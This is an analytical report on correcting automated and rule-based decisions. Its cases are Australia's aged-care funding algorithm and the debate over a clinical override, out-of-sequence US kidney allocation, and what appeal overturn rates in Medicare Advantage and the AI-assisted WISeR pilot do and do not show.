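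None of these figures is the algorithm's error rate. People who think their level is wrong are more likely to complain, so a sample of complaints will contain more errors than a random sample of decisions. But many people who got the wrong level won't have known it, or won't have had the energy to ask for a review. The department says it completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace, assessors would have completed about 117,000 in the seven months to June, and fewer than 1% would have led to a request. The 132 changed decisions would be about 0.1% of the total, far too low to be a believable error rate for such a complicated assessment.

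The figures also cover all reviewable decisions by the assessment organisations, not only funding levels. If reviewers must apply the same criteria as the algorithm, they will usually change a result only when they find a wrong or missing answer. Someone with motor neurone disease whose answers were all correct might be among the 92 who lost. So the reviews can provide evidence of bad inputs but can't show how often the formula itself is wrong.

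The rise in requests is more informative. Requests rose from about 14 a month in 2024–25 (170 over the year) to about 141 a month under the new system. That is roughly a tenfold increase, not the sixfold one critics often cite from the raw totals. Publicity may explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it, and the department should have responded by checking a random sample of decisions.

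### The Ombudsman's report

Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, began investigating in April 2026 and published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He considered that, without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but he was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. He also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One called for plain explanations, published algorithms and routes to review, and the other for a body to audit automated decisions.

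Anderson rejected the department's reliance on its trials. *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, a UA.News article citing The Guardian, reports his finding that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier laws, while public statements gave the impression that they concerned the current version. The department had also failed to check that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. This failure is serious because assessors can influence the result only through the answers they enter.

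Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes the watchdog's harshest finding, that the department did not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created and may still not understand them. This fits the October 2025 emails in which, less than two weeks before launch, staff were working out what the override could do.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. Orange City Life reports that Anderson nevertheless said many outcomes were inappropriate, presumably based on complaints and individual cases. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one such case, in which a woman with a progressive neurological disease faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs. These cases can show that the system needs a way to correct mistakes, but not whether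 it makes more of them than the old assessors did.

The most important of his ten recommendations is to change the law so that a delegate can substitute a different decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

### Attempts to restore the override

Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, introduced a bill in June 2026 that would let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result when, in their clinical judgement, it is wrong. The bill would also require decision letters to explain how the department had used the tool, and would give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm's result was wrong. This right could lead to many more requests than an override for new cases.

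The Senate passed the bill although Labor, the governing party, voted against it. The Nationals say that the Greens, One Nation and Pocock supported it. Aged Care Insite reports that Labor then moved to shut down debate and the bill stalled. The government argues that unfettered discretion would make the system less fair and slower. The worry about fairness is reasonable, but it is less clear why an assessor changing a level on the spot would slow the system more than a months-long review.

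The government had already announced a three-month review of the tool, but *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026) reported that it would not cover human oversight. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reported that by early July the minister was promising an oversight mechanism. An independent review of both algorithms is now due to report in the first half of 2027. In November a Senate committee chaired by Greens senator Penny Allman-Payne published an interim report with 19 recommendations, including one to allow an override at the point of assessment. Head Topics reports that senators from several parties were highly critical of the system.

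### Disability budgets

The National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities, is moving in the same direction. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes the scheme as a closer parallel to the aged-care tool than Robodebt, which sent out debt notices without human involvement in individual cases. In both home care and disability support, a person may still conduct the interview, but a scoring tool with unpublished weights converts the answers into numbers.

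Officials in the disability scheme traditionally decided which supports were "reasonable and necessary" for a person, and the tribunal could reconsider their decisions and approve different supports. In the new system, a needs assessment generates the budget, and the tribunal has less power to change it. Suppose the assessment sets a budget of $60,000 for a man whose wife does most of his care, and she then falls ill. A tribunal with full powers could decide that he needs $75,000. If it could only order a new assessment, he would get more money only if the assessment questions captured his wife's illness and the formula gave it enough weight.

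In August 2026 parliament also passed a law on automating discretionary judgements in the scheme. These are harder to automate than calculations, because to have software decide whether a support is reasonable, somebody must either write fixed criteria or train a model on past decisions. Fixed criteria replace the discretion with a rule, which legislators should debate openly. A trained model would reduce the differences between officials' decisions but would repeat whatever mistakes officials made on average. In either case, unless a person has the power to decide differently when the facts don't fit, the discretion no longer exists, even if the statute still mentions it.

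### Three ways to correct a result

Since June 2026 the argument in aged care has mostly been about who should be able to correct the algorithm's results, and how.

| Remedy | If an answer is wrong | If the answers are right but the level is unsuitable | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the answers | Corrects the result | Doesn't help, unless the assessor bends the answers | Can hide disagreement with the formula |
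| Escalating to the department | Corrects the result, but slowly | Helps if the law lets the department depart from the formula | Delay, and only for cases that somebody refers |
| Full override | Corrects the result at once | Corrects the result at once | Differences between assessors return |

The department's first step was to allow changes to finalised assessments. Previously, nobody could edit them, even to correct an obvious mistake. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that, from 29 June, delegates could return an assessment for changes and see both the original and revised results. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called this a workaround that lets the department avoid admitting a problem. The change was still worth making, because many errors probably come from wrong answers.

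But editing may also tempt assessors to choose the answers that produce the result they want, as some staff in Polish job centres did. The department has started to show assessors more about how each answer affects the outcome, which will help them to spot mistakes but also to manipulate the result. Since the software keeps both results, auditors could look for assessors whose changes often move people just into the next level. An assessor who enters a false answer may be right about what the person needs, but the record will be wrong and the department won't learn that the formula failed.

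Escalation would keep decisions more consistent, because one team could compare difficult cases from across the country. In July the government announced a process for referring cases to the department. It expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. Anderson doubted that the July process was enough. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people with complaints about aged care, called the escalation pathway sensible but wanted more detail about appeals.

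Delay may be the biggest difficulty. The department finalised 606 review requests in seven months, or about 87 a month. If assessors referred 1% of 200,000 assessments a year, they would add about 167 cases a month. Unless the new team were much faster, people with quickly worsening conditions would have to wait for a decision as well as for care.

A full override avoids this delay and lets the person who has met the applicant act on what the algorithm ignored. The government is right that overrides could bring back some of the old inequality. That seems to justify requiring a written explanation and a second clinician's approval, particularly for large increases, but not banning overrides. The government could first allow them in a few randomly chosen regions and have other clinicians reassess a sample of people there and elsewhere, without seeing the original level. It would then know how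 often the algorithm is wrong and whether assessors' overrides improve the decisions, neither of which it knew when it imposed the ban.

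## Overriding the waiting list for donor organs in the United States

In the United States, a computer ranks the patients for each donated organ, but the staff who offer the organ to hospitals can choose to depart from the ranking. In 2024 they did so for more than a fifth of kidneys transplanted from deceased donors, and the committee that was supposed to review such cases almost never objected.

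### How the list works and how staff skip it

For each organ, the computer removes incompatible patients and those whose hospitals have said in advance that they would refuse that kind of organ. It then ranks the rest on a list called the match run. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reports that a kidney patient's position depends mainly on waiting time, with adjustments for children, distance, and patients whose immune systems would attack most kidneys.

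About 55 nonprofit bodies, called organ procurement organisations, recover organs under government contracts. One of them offers the kidney to the first patient's hospital, where surgeons accept or decline on the patient's behalf. If they decline, the offer should go to the next patient. This takes time, and a kidney deteriorates in cold storage until nobody can use it.

Staff who fear running out of time can allocate the kidney "out of sequence". Ashlagi and Roth (2026), in *Out of Sequence Offers*, describe a common method, the open offer, in which staff choose a hospital, which can give the kidney to any of its patients. Hospitals with patients higher on the list may never learn that the kidney was available. Staff enter a code for each patient they skip, but no national standard has defined when skipping is justified.

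### Growth from 2020 to 2024

In 2018 about 1 in 45 transplanted organs of all kinds was allocated out of sequence, according to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile Index Rescoring*. This table, based on counts by Yu and colleagues from the national registry, shows what happened to kidneys afterwards. A "split pair" means that one of a donor's kidneys followed the list and the other did not.

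| Year | Kidneys transplanted out of sequence | Median list position where skipping began, split pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 328 | 393 |
| 2021 | 789 | 66 |
| 2022 | 2,089 | 46 |
| 2023 | 3,489 | 27 |
| 2024 | 4,595 | 28 |

In 2024, the figure was 22.6% of kidney transplants from deceased donors. Staff also stopped following the list much sooner than they used to.

In *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities*, Mohan and colleagues report lower numbers, rising from 2.3% of transplants in 2020 to 15.8% (2,931 kidneys) in 2023. Much of the difference in 2023 probably comes from labelling, because Yu's team also searched the notes staff typed under the code "other, specify" for phrases such as "open offer". *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation* found 430 out-of-sequence transplants mislabelled under that code in 2023,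 or 12% of the out-of-sequence total. Five procurement organisations were responsible for 66% of the mislabelled transplants.

The out-of-sequence share also varied between organisations, from 0% at some to 43% at another in 2022 and 2023, according to *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* (Liyanage, Akizhanov and colleagues, 2024).

### Would the kidneys have gone to waste?

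The procurement organisations say they skip patients to save organs. Dorrie Dils, president of their association, told the New York Times that the practice "speaks to the desperation of making sure that organ gets transplanted" (*Organ transplant system 'in chaos' as waiting lists are ignored*, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025). The government grades these organisations partly on how many organs reach patients and plans to remove the worst performers. It also judges hospitals on how their patients fare, which gives surgeons a reason to refuse risky kidneys.

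Nobody knows q, the share of out-of-sequence kidneys that would otherwise have gone unused. Each of those kidneys is an extra transplant. The rest would have gone to somebody higher on the list, so skipping displaced that person without saving a kidney. If q was 50% in 2024, about 2,300 people got a transplant that would not otherwise have happened, and about 2,300 others missed out on a kidney that went to somebody below them on the list. As in the override formula, the case for skipping depends on how often staff are right.

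Some evidence suggests that when staff skip patients on the waiting list, the kidneys involved are, on the whole, harder to place. Liyanage's team found that 51% of kidneys placed out of sequence had been declined by at least ten hospitals before staff departed from the list. Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*, trained a model to predict which donors' kidneys would go unused. Its average prediction was 0.22 for donors whose kidneys were placed in list order, 0.40 for donors with a kidney placed out of sequence, and 0.72 for donors whose kidneys went unused.

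But 0.40 is not an estimate of q. The predictions average about 0.36 across all the test donors, but only 23% of those donors' kidneys went unused, so the model is better at ranking donors than at estimating probabilities. It also counted every kidney that skipping may have saved as one that was easy enough to use, which would make such kidneys look less at risk of going unused than they are.

Other evidence suggests that q is well below 100%. Mohan and colleagues found that 41% of the out-of-sequence kidneys were in the better half on the standard quality index. In Liyanage's data, 4.5% went out of sequence before anyone had declined them.

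The split pairs are harder to explain. The kidney that followed the list typically went to the 9th patient on it, and the other kidney from the same donor went to the 462nd. If the donor's age or health had been the obstacle, the first kidney should have been hard to place too. The hospital that took the first kidney was an obvious place to offer the second, yet only 14% of the second kidneys went there. The second kidneys spent a median of 24 hours in cold storage, compared with 19 for the first. The recipients of the two kidneys did about equally well.

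There are innocent explanations for some of this. A single kidney can have a damaged artery, which the registry doesn't record, and a hospital may not want to take the same risk twice. 58% of the second kidneys were right kidneys, which usually have a shorter vein and can be harder to transplant. But the total rose from 97 kidneys in 2020 to 1,698 in 2024, and anatomy is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

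Mohan and colleagues found that skipping patients on the waiting list had no appreciable effect on how many kidneys were used. Staff placed about 3,200 more kidneys out of sequence in 2023 than in 2020. Hospitals and procurement organisations recover roughly 26,000 kidneys a year, so if half of the additional 3,200 would otherwise have gone unused, skipping should have cut the unused share by about 6 percentage points. According to *Organ groups, hospitals skirt transplant waiting lists* in Becker's Hospital Review, the discard rate rose as the practice became more common.

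Defenders can reply that donors were getting older and sicker, so even more kidneys would have gone to waste without skipping. They may be right, but Liyanage and colleagues concluded that the data now collected can't settle the matter. One reason, according to Ashlagi and Roth, is that nobody records the open offers that hospitals refuse. If staff make open offers for 100 kidneys and place 60, the registry shows the 60 but not the 40 failed attempts, so researchers can't calculate how often skipping works. The value of q is probably well above zero and well below one, but such a wide range is a poor basis for deciding who gets a fifth of the kidneys.

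### Who gained and who lost

Because both kidneys in a split pair come from the same donor, they allow a fairly clean comparison of recipients.

| Recipients, 2020–2024 | Kidney that followed the list | Kidney out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 57 | 60 |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| College degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
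| Transplant before any dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median time on dialysis, for the others | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |

These figures don't measure income directly, but the data on private insurance and education suggest that better-off patients gained. People who had spent years on dialysis most clearly lost out, because waiting time counts the most toward a patient's place on the list.

The results for race and sex depend on the comparison. Out-of-sequence recipients in the split pairs were more often men, but Liyanage's team found that recipients were more likely to be women than the candidates whom staff had skipped. *Designing a Better Allocation System for 'Out of Sequence' Deceased Donor Organs* (Glasgow, 2025) describes another study, in which recipients were less likely to be white. Jesse Schold, who co-wrote that study, says it is debatable whether the differences were clinically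 appropriate. The age difference, at least, may be sensible, because an older patient has less to gain from waiting years for a better kidney.

Some of the inequality comes from the choice of hospital. Large hospitals received a disproportionate share of these kidneys, and so did hospitals whose waiting patients were more often white and better educated. Patients seldom know about these differences when they choose where to register. KSAT's *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (2026) reports that Katherine Screws didn't learn how much hospitals differ in which organs they accept until a procurement organisation showed her its data. She moved to a hospital across the country and had a transplant within weeks.

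### The 2025 investigation and the federal response

The Times analysed more than 500,000 transplants of all organs and published its findings in February 2025. Marcus Edsall-Parr, aged 15, was first in line for a kidney that went to a man 3,557 places below him. Over five years, more than 1,200 people died after staff skipped them when they were near the top of a list. Skipping did not necessarily cause these deaths, because the patients' doctors might have declined the organs anyway.

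In Los Angeles, the procurement organisation OneLegacy offered a heart to two patients on the waiting list and then made an open offer to a hospital, which gave it to the patient ranked 115th. Damon Gault, who was ranked eighth, died six weeks later. OneLegacy said that it had less than 12 hours to find a recipient and that the hospital was already sending a surgeon for the donor's lungs. That may be a good reason for skipping patients, but Gault's fiancée learned from reporters that he had missed a chance at the heart. The national review committee closed more than 99.5% of such cases without action.

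After seeing a summary of the findings, the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees transplantation, directed the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network on 21 February 2025 to propose a remedy. The network writes the allocation rules. Its plan, OPTN (2025), included an audit of the "other, specify" code, more specific codes, an enforceable definition of an offer, and a public tool showing how often patients miss organs they had matched with. The network expected the new codes alone to take 14 to 19 months. In August it sent members an operational definition of allocation out of sequence, which The Alliance's *Staying Compliant with OPTN Allocation Policy* (2025) reproduces.

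By January 2026 the network's board was discussing a standard fast track for hard-to-place kidneys, time-stamped electronic offers and routine audits, though all of these were conceptual, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2026). The following month patient groups complained in a letter that federal direction on lungs appeared to override the unanimous advice of the network's expert committee. They also claimed that the out-of-sequence problem in lungs had largely resolved itself (Lung Transplant Foundation, 2026). The kidney figures above can't test that claim, and because they end in 2024, they can't show whether the directive worked.

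Meanwhile, another federal agency was pushing for more organs. Medicare's January 2026 proposal, covered in The Independent's *Less-than-perfect organs for transplant list recipients is Medicare’s latest proposal*, would make procurement organisations track "medically complex" organs and would strengthen the government's power to remove poor performers. In October, KSAT reported that about 1 in 5 donated organs still went unused, that some procurement organisations faced closure, and that OneLegacy and others were suing to prevent closures. The plaintiffs argue that their performance grades depend partly on surgeons' decisions. An organisation that could lose its contract for placing too few organs has a strong reason to stop following the waiting list early, regardless of the transplant network's instructions.

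### Changing the rule for everyone

When the ranking is wrong for a whole class of patients, changing it is usually better than skipping people one at a time. For example, American doctors used to estimate kidney function with equations that gave Black patients higher results, which delayed their placement on the waiting list. National guidelines ended this in 2021, and the transplant network later required hospitals to credit affected Black candidates with the time they had lost.

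HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* reports that 21,119 candidates received a median of 1.7 years of waiting-time credit between January 2023 and June 2025. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* adds that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The correction also displaced other candidates, because it created no extra kidneys, but it applied a published rule to everyone in the same position, including people who would never have known to complain. However, it relied on hospitals to submit the corrections, and they did so unevenly.

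The same approach could replace much of today's skipping. At present a kidney from a young donor is offered first to young patients, even after a bad biopsy has made them likely to refuse it. Ashlagi and Roth propose drawing up a new list after each refusal, using whatever staff have learned about the organ. *Fixing a Mismatch* proposes a simpler rule that puts older local patients first for older kidneys. Staff already seem to favour older recipients when they allocate kidneys out of order, so this would turn a common exception into a rule that people could read and dispute.

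### Disciplining the overrides that remain

No ranking can account for every event, such as a cancelled flight with a kidney on board, so staff will still need some freedom to skip patients. They should have a list of permitted reasons in advance. For that list, hospitals' early refusals of a kidney are more informative than a threshold on the standard quality index, which did not increase the use of kidneys in an earlier attempt to speed up offers. The model by Guan and colleagues predicted unused kidneys better with these refusals and no biopsy (an AUC of 0.90) than with a biopsy and no refusals (0.88).

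If refusals trigger the fast track, a hospital might refuse a kidney early to push it there, and then accept it for a favoured patient. In Britain, after a few refusals for reasons related to the organ, a kidney is offered to every transplant centre at once. Britain has only 12 centres and the United States has more than 200, so American staff would need to offer the kidney to centres in batches. If several hospitals accept, the kidney should go to the highest-ranked patient among them, as the network's board has discussed. Hospitals would then gain much less from refusing early.

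Staff should also record the specific reason for each bypass, such as "eight hospitals refused after the biopsy", before they make the open offer. In Guan's data, 96% of the out-of-sequence kidneys had a code meaning that staff made no offer because they were attempting expedited placement, which restates the decision without explaining it. Staff currently have 30 days to complete the record, and the network admits that its timestamps are unreliable. Staff should also log failed open offers so that researchers can estimate how often skipping the list works.

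The network should publish each organisation's bypass rate, but ranking them on that rate alone would be unfair to organisations with many older donors. It would also tempt staff to hide bypasses under "other". A better table would compare kidneys predicted to be similarly hard to place, show how many each organisation failed to place, and count the free-text cases.

Reviewers also need to look at the patients who were skipped. They can't examine thousands of cases closely, but they could draw a random sample, send each donor's details to the skipped patients' hospitals without revealing what happened to the organ, and ask whether they would have accepted it. Surgeons might say yes more often in a review than when called at three in the morning, but a large number of acceptances would still show that an organisation was abandoning the list too early. Hospitals should also tell patients when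 they are skipped, because patients who might have a complaint currently don't usually know it.

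## How appeals correct errors, and how many they miss

Appeals rely on the person harmed by an error to find it. That person has to learn of the decision, work out what is wrong with it, complain in time and persuade a reviewer who has the power to change it. When staff skip a patient on the kidney waiting list, for example, the patient can seldom object because nobody tells them. The losses at each step compound. If an appeal has seven steps, and 80% of the wrongly refused people who reach each step get through it, only 21% (0.8⁷) get what they should have had.

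### From notice to remedy

The agency has to tell people that it has made a decision and that software made or influenced it. An allocation system can leave someone out without producing a refusal letter, for example by ranking them so low that their turn never comes. A request can also sit in a queue, and until somebody decides it, there is no refusal to appeal. In an AI-assisted Medicare programme described below, one request went unanswered for 83 days, according to records that EFF, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the government. People who don't know that software was involved may also look for the wrong kind of error, for example by disputing the assessor's opinion when the fault is in the points table.

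The reasons for a refusal must be specific enough to answer. D can dispute "recent falls: none", but "your assessed need is below the threshold" gives D nothing to dispute. Software that picks a standard paragraph for each type of refusal can easily send thousands of people letters as vague as the second example. D also needs the file the software used, because the wrong fact may have come from a hospital database that D has never seen.

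Deadlines get harder to meet when an agency automates only the refusals. Software can refuse thousands of people overnight, but each person still needs as long as before to get a doctor's letter. The appeals office may be no faster either. If it can decide 500 appeals a month and receives 800, after a year it has a backlog of 3,600, and a new appellant waits about seven months. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) recalls that Medicare audits by contractors on contingency fees once created a significant backlog of appeals.

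People who already receive a benefit can get through a slow appeal if the agency keeps paying them in the meantime. Software that stops payments on the date of the decision must be programmed to wait when somebody appeals. Otherwise, a caseworker may have no way to restart the payments. Continued payment does not help new applicants, and people who lose their appeals may have to repay the money. If one person keeps a care package during an appeal, another goes on waiting for one.

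The reviewer must then be able to reach a different result. Review fails most plainly when the reviewer runs the same tool on the same inputs. D's file still doesn't mention the fall, so the software gives 69 again, and the agency reports that it has confirmed the score. A language model may give a different result on the second run, but only by chance. If it recommends refusal in 80% of runs on a given file, one appellant in five will win on a re-run, whatever the merits. A real review has to change the facts considered, the rule applied or the person judging. A new person may make little difference if they see the software's recommendation before reading the file.

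Finally, an appeal must be decided soon enough to help. In Medicare Advantage, the American programme discussed next, insurers have up to 30 days to decide a standard appeal and 72 hours for an urgent one (24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year*, 2026). Patients who appealed refusals of nursing-facility care waited six days on average, and 17% waited ten or more, according to official figures cited in *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*, a statement by the nursing homes' trade group, AHCA/NCAL. Many of them would have spent those days in a hospital bed. In a Virginia case in which nobody alleges that AI played a part, Sheldon Ekirch won after two years, during which her parents spent about $90,000 on her infusions (CBS News' *I was fighting to survive*). Without their savings, she might have missed two years of treatment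 that a later win could not restore.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are wrong refusals. Fifty of the people it wrongly refused appeal and 30 win, so appeals correct 3% of the wrong refusals. Another 50 people, whom the agency was right to refuse, also appeal and lose, so the overturn rate is 30 out of 100 appeals, or 30%. The first column below shows this agency, and the other two columns show agencies that would report the same overturn rate.

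| | Base case | Fewer errors | More appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in 10,000 decisions | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Of those, people who win | 30 | 30 | 300 |
| Rightly refused people who appeal and lose | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Overturn rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Share of errors corrected | 3% | 30% | 30% |
| Errors left | 970 | 70 | 700 |

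Let a be the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and s the share of those appeals that succeed. Appeals correct a × s of the errors, which is 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%, in the base case. An agency that looks only at its appeals can't calculate a, because it doesn't know how many people it wrongly refused. It can't calculate s either, because it doesn't know which of the people who lost their appeals were wrongly refused, as 20 were in the base case.

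The overturn rate can also rise when a system improves. If the agency explained its refusals so clearly that the 50 people with hopeless cases didn't appeal, the rate would double to 60%, even though the agency made no more errors than before. An agency with a target for a low overturn rate could meet it by rejecting more good appeals.

### Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American public health insurance for people over 65 or disabled. More than half of them get it through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to cover them. Doctors must ask the insurer for permission, known as prior authorisation, before many expensive treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a health research organisation, reports that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests that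 year, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. The data cover all refusals, whether or not AI was involved, so they aren't evidence about AI in particular.

Multiplying the two rates shows that insurers reversed about 9% of all refusals. Nobody appealed 88.5% of refusals. If every appeal reached the right result, the share of refusals that were wrong could be almost anywhere between 9%, if all the unappealed refusals were right, and 98%, if they were all wrong.

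A more recent analysis, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), covers only the largest insurers. In 2025 they refused 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. These figures don't show that insurers became stricter, because KFF used different data and weighted them by enrolment. Insurers now have to publish the percentage of appeals that succeed but not the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

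The high overturn rates have at least three possible explanations. Many refusals may have been wrong. Others may have been reasonable until the doctor sent missing records. An executive at Duly Health and Care, an Illinois medical practice, told Bloomberg that about 60% of the appeals it won involved administrative problems of this kind, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Half of Denials Get Reversed*. Insurers may also give in to avoid outside review. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the insurer's public quality rating. Insurers reversed only 47% of appealed refusals in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the Affordable Care Act marketplace, two public markets without automatic outside review. This fits the third explanation, although those markets differ in other ways. Automatic review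 seems to help patients who appeal, but an insurer that expects few appeals can still save money by refusing first.

Figures for care after a hospital stay show how misleading overturn rates can be. The first three columns come from federal reports on requests made in June 2024, summarised in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and the last is calculated from them.

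| Care requested | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Refusals reversed per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 8.4 |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 31% | 43% | 7.2 |
| Nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 2.1 |

Nursing-facility decisions had by far the highest overturn rate but the fewest reversals per 100 requests. Even if unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones, insurers would have wrongly refused about 11 of every 100 nursing-facility requests, compared with about 23 of every 100 for each kind of hospital. The 95% overturn rate is still alarming, because it suggests that insurers turned away many people who needed care, including some of the 82% who didn't appeal.

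Patients have sued insurers over algorithms used in coverage decisions. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* describes one suit against a prominent Medicare Advantage insurer, in which the plaintiffs claim that appeals reversed more than 90% of the refusals and that the insurer's tool therefore has a high error rate. These are allegations, not court findings, and even if the 90% figure is right, it doesn't show that the tool has a high error rate.

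*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group, processed half of the requests for nursing-facility care. It refused 14% of them, while insurers that did the work themselves refused 11%. Insurers later reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. The inspector general questioned whether insurers train and supervise their contractors properly. These figures don't show whether an algorithm was to blame. Finding out would require comparing the software's recommendations with the staff's decisions and the patients' needs, including those of patients who never appealed.

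### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which pays doctors and hospitals directly, has seldom required prior authorisation. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began testing it with AI in six states. The pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers 13 kinds of service, including spinal injections for pain and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS has a reasonable case for checking some of these, since average spending per skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Six technology companies, one for each state, compare requests with Medicare's existing rules. CMS says only a licensed clinician can recommend not paying.

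HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared use of the services in the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, visits fell relative to other states by 15.0% for epidural steroid injections and by 19.5% for the other services. Neprash says they can't yet tell whether the patients who missed out needed the care, so the fall could mean less waste, more untreated pain or both.

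According to the EFF records, two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington State, refused more requests than it approved. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS later required Virtix to submit a plan for meeting the 72-hour limit on decisions. In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready. Approval rates from the early months are therefore weak evidence of how well the AI works.

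CMS pays the WISeR companies a share of the money their refusals save, but nothing for refusals that are reversed on appeal. This safeguard can be strong only if people appeal. In traditional Medicare's older and smaller prior-authorisation programmes, providers and patients appealed 6.4% of refusals in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals. At the same rates, a WISeR company would lose its fee on fewer than 2 refusals in 100. Low scores for quality reduce its payments by only 5% to 10%.

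Appeals may be even rarer in WISeR. DLA Piper explains that a provider who receives a refusal in advance can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim. A clinic that does this risks never being paid. If it won't take that risk, the patient has no appeal, and the refusal isn't counted in the overturn rate. In June, members of Congress who oppose the pilot complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data on it (Office of Rep. DelBene (2026)). When CMS does publish appeal figures, a small number of reversals will be poor evidence that the refusals were right.

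### Who does not appeal

Many patients don't know they can appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). Good data on who gives up, and why, are scarce, but in the Medicare figures, people seem to appeal more when more is at stake. Traditional Medicare pays on average $16,000 for a nursing-facility stay, $24,000 for a rehabilitation stay and $43,000 for a long-term care hospital stay, and the share of refusals that people appealed rose in the same order. These are only three data points, and patients in the three settings differ in other ways.

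Appeals also depend on who can do the paperwork. The Iowa Clinic, a doctor-owned practice, has about 30 employees working on prior authorisations. A patient of a small practice may have to manage alone, while ill. A quarter of insured adults told KFF that they had trouble with specific terms their insurer used. Appeal rates also differ widely between insurers. In 2024, people appealed 1.6% of Kaiser's refusals and 19.9% of CVS Health's. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, so the doctors may settle some disagreements with Kaiser before it refuses, or they may be reluctant to challenge a refusal.

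Automation probably further discourages some people from appealing. They may find it hard to believe that a computer added up wrongly, and they may have no caseworker to ask. Many people also can't see the error, like the Australian home-care applicants who had no access to the funding equations.

AI could make appealing easier. Claimable, a company that uses AI to write appeal letters, helped Amy Smith, a Kentucky teacher with a rare cancer, get approval for a liver transplant after several refusals. If such tools spread, more people will appeal, including both people who were wrongly refused and people with weak cases. The overturn rate could then rise or fall without any change in the original decisions, and an appeals office with the same staff would fall behind.

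### Using appeals to find systematic errors

An agency can learn much more from its appeals if it records why each decision changed.

| Reason for the reversal | What to check next |
|---|---|
| A fact in the file was wrong | Other files that took the fact from the same source |
| The claimant supplied missing evidence | Whether the agency had asked for it clearly |
| The software departed from the rule | Every case that the same version decided |
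| The reviewer judged the same facts differently | Whether the rule suits such cases |
| The agency gave in without deciding | A sample of similar refusals |

The last row matters because an agency that quietly concedes an appeal can avoid finding out what went wrong. In Michigan, most of the reversals in the second review came from averaged wages. American health insurers don't have to publish the reasons for their reversals or even the type of care involved. CMS is testing a system for collecting figures by service this year and expects to require them from 2027. The inspector general wants CMS to collect data on each request, including which contractor handled it. Such data can also reveal patterns that no single appellant would see. For example, insurers refused 40% of nursing-facility requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, but only 11% of requests from other people.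 There may be a good reason for the difference, but someone should investigate it.

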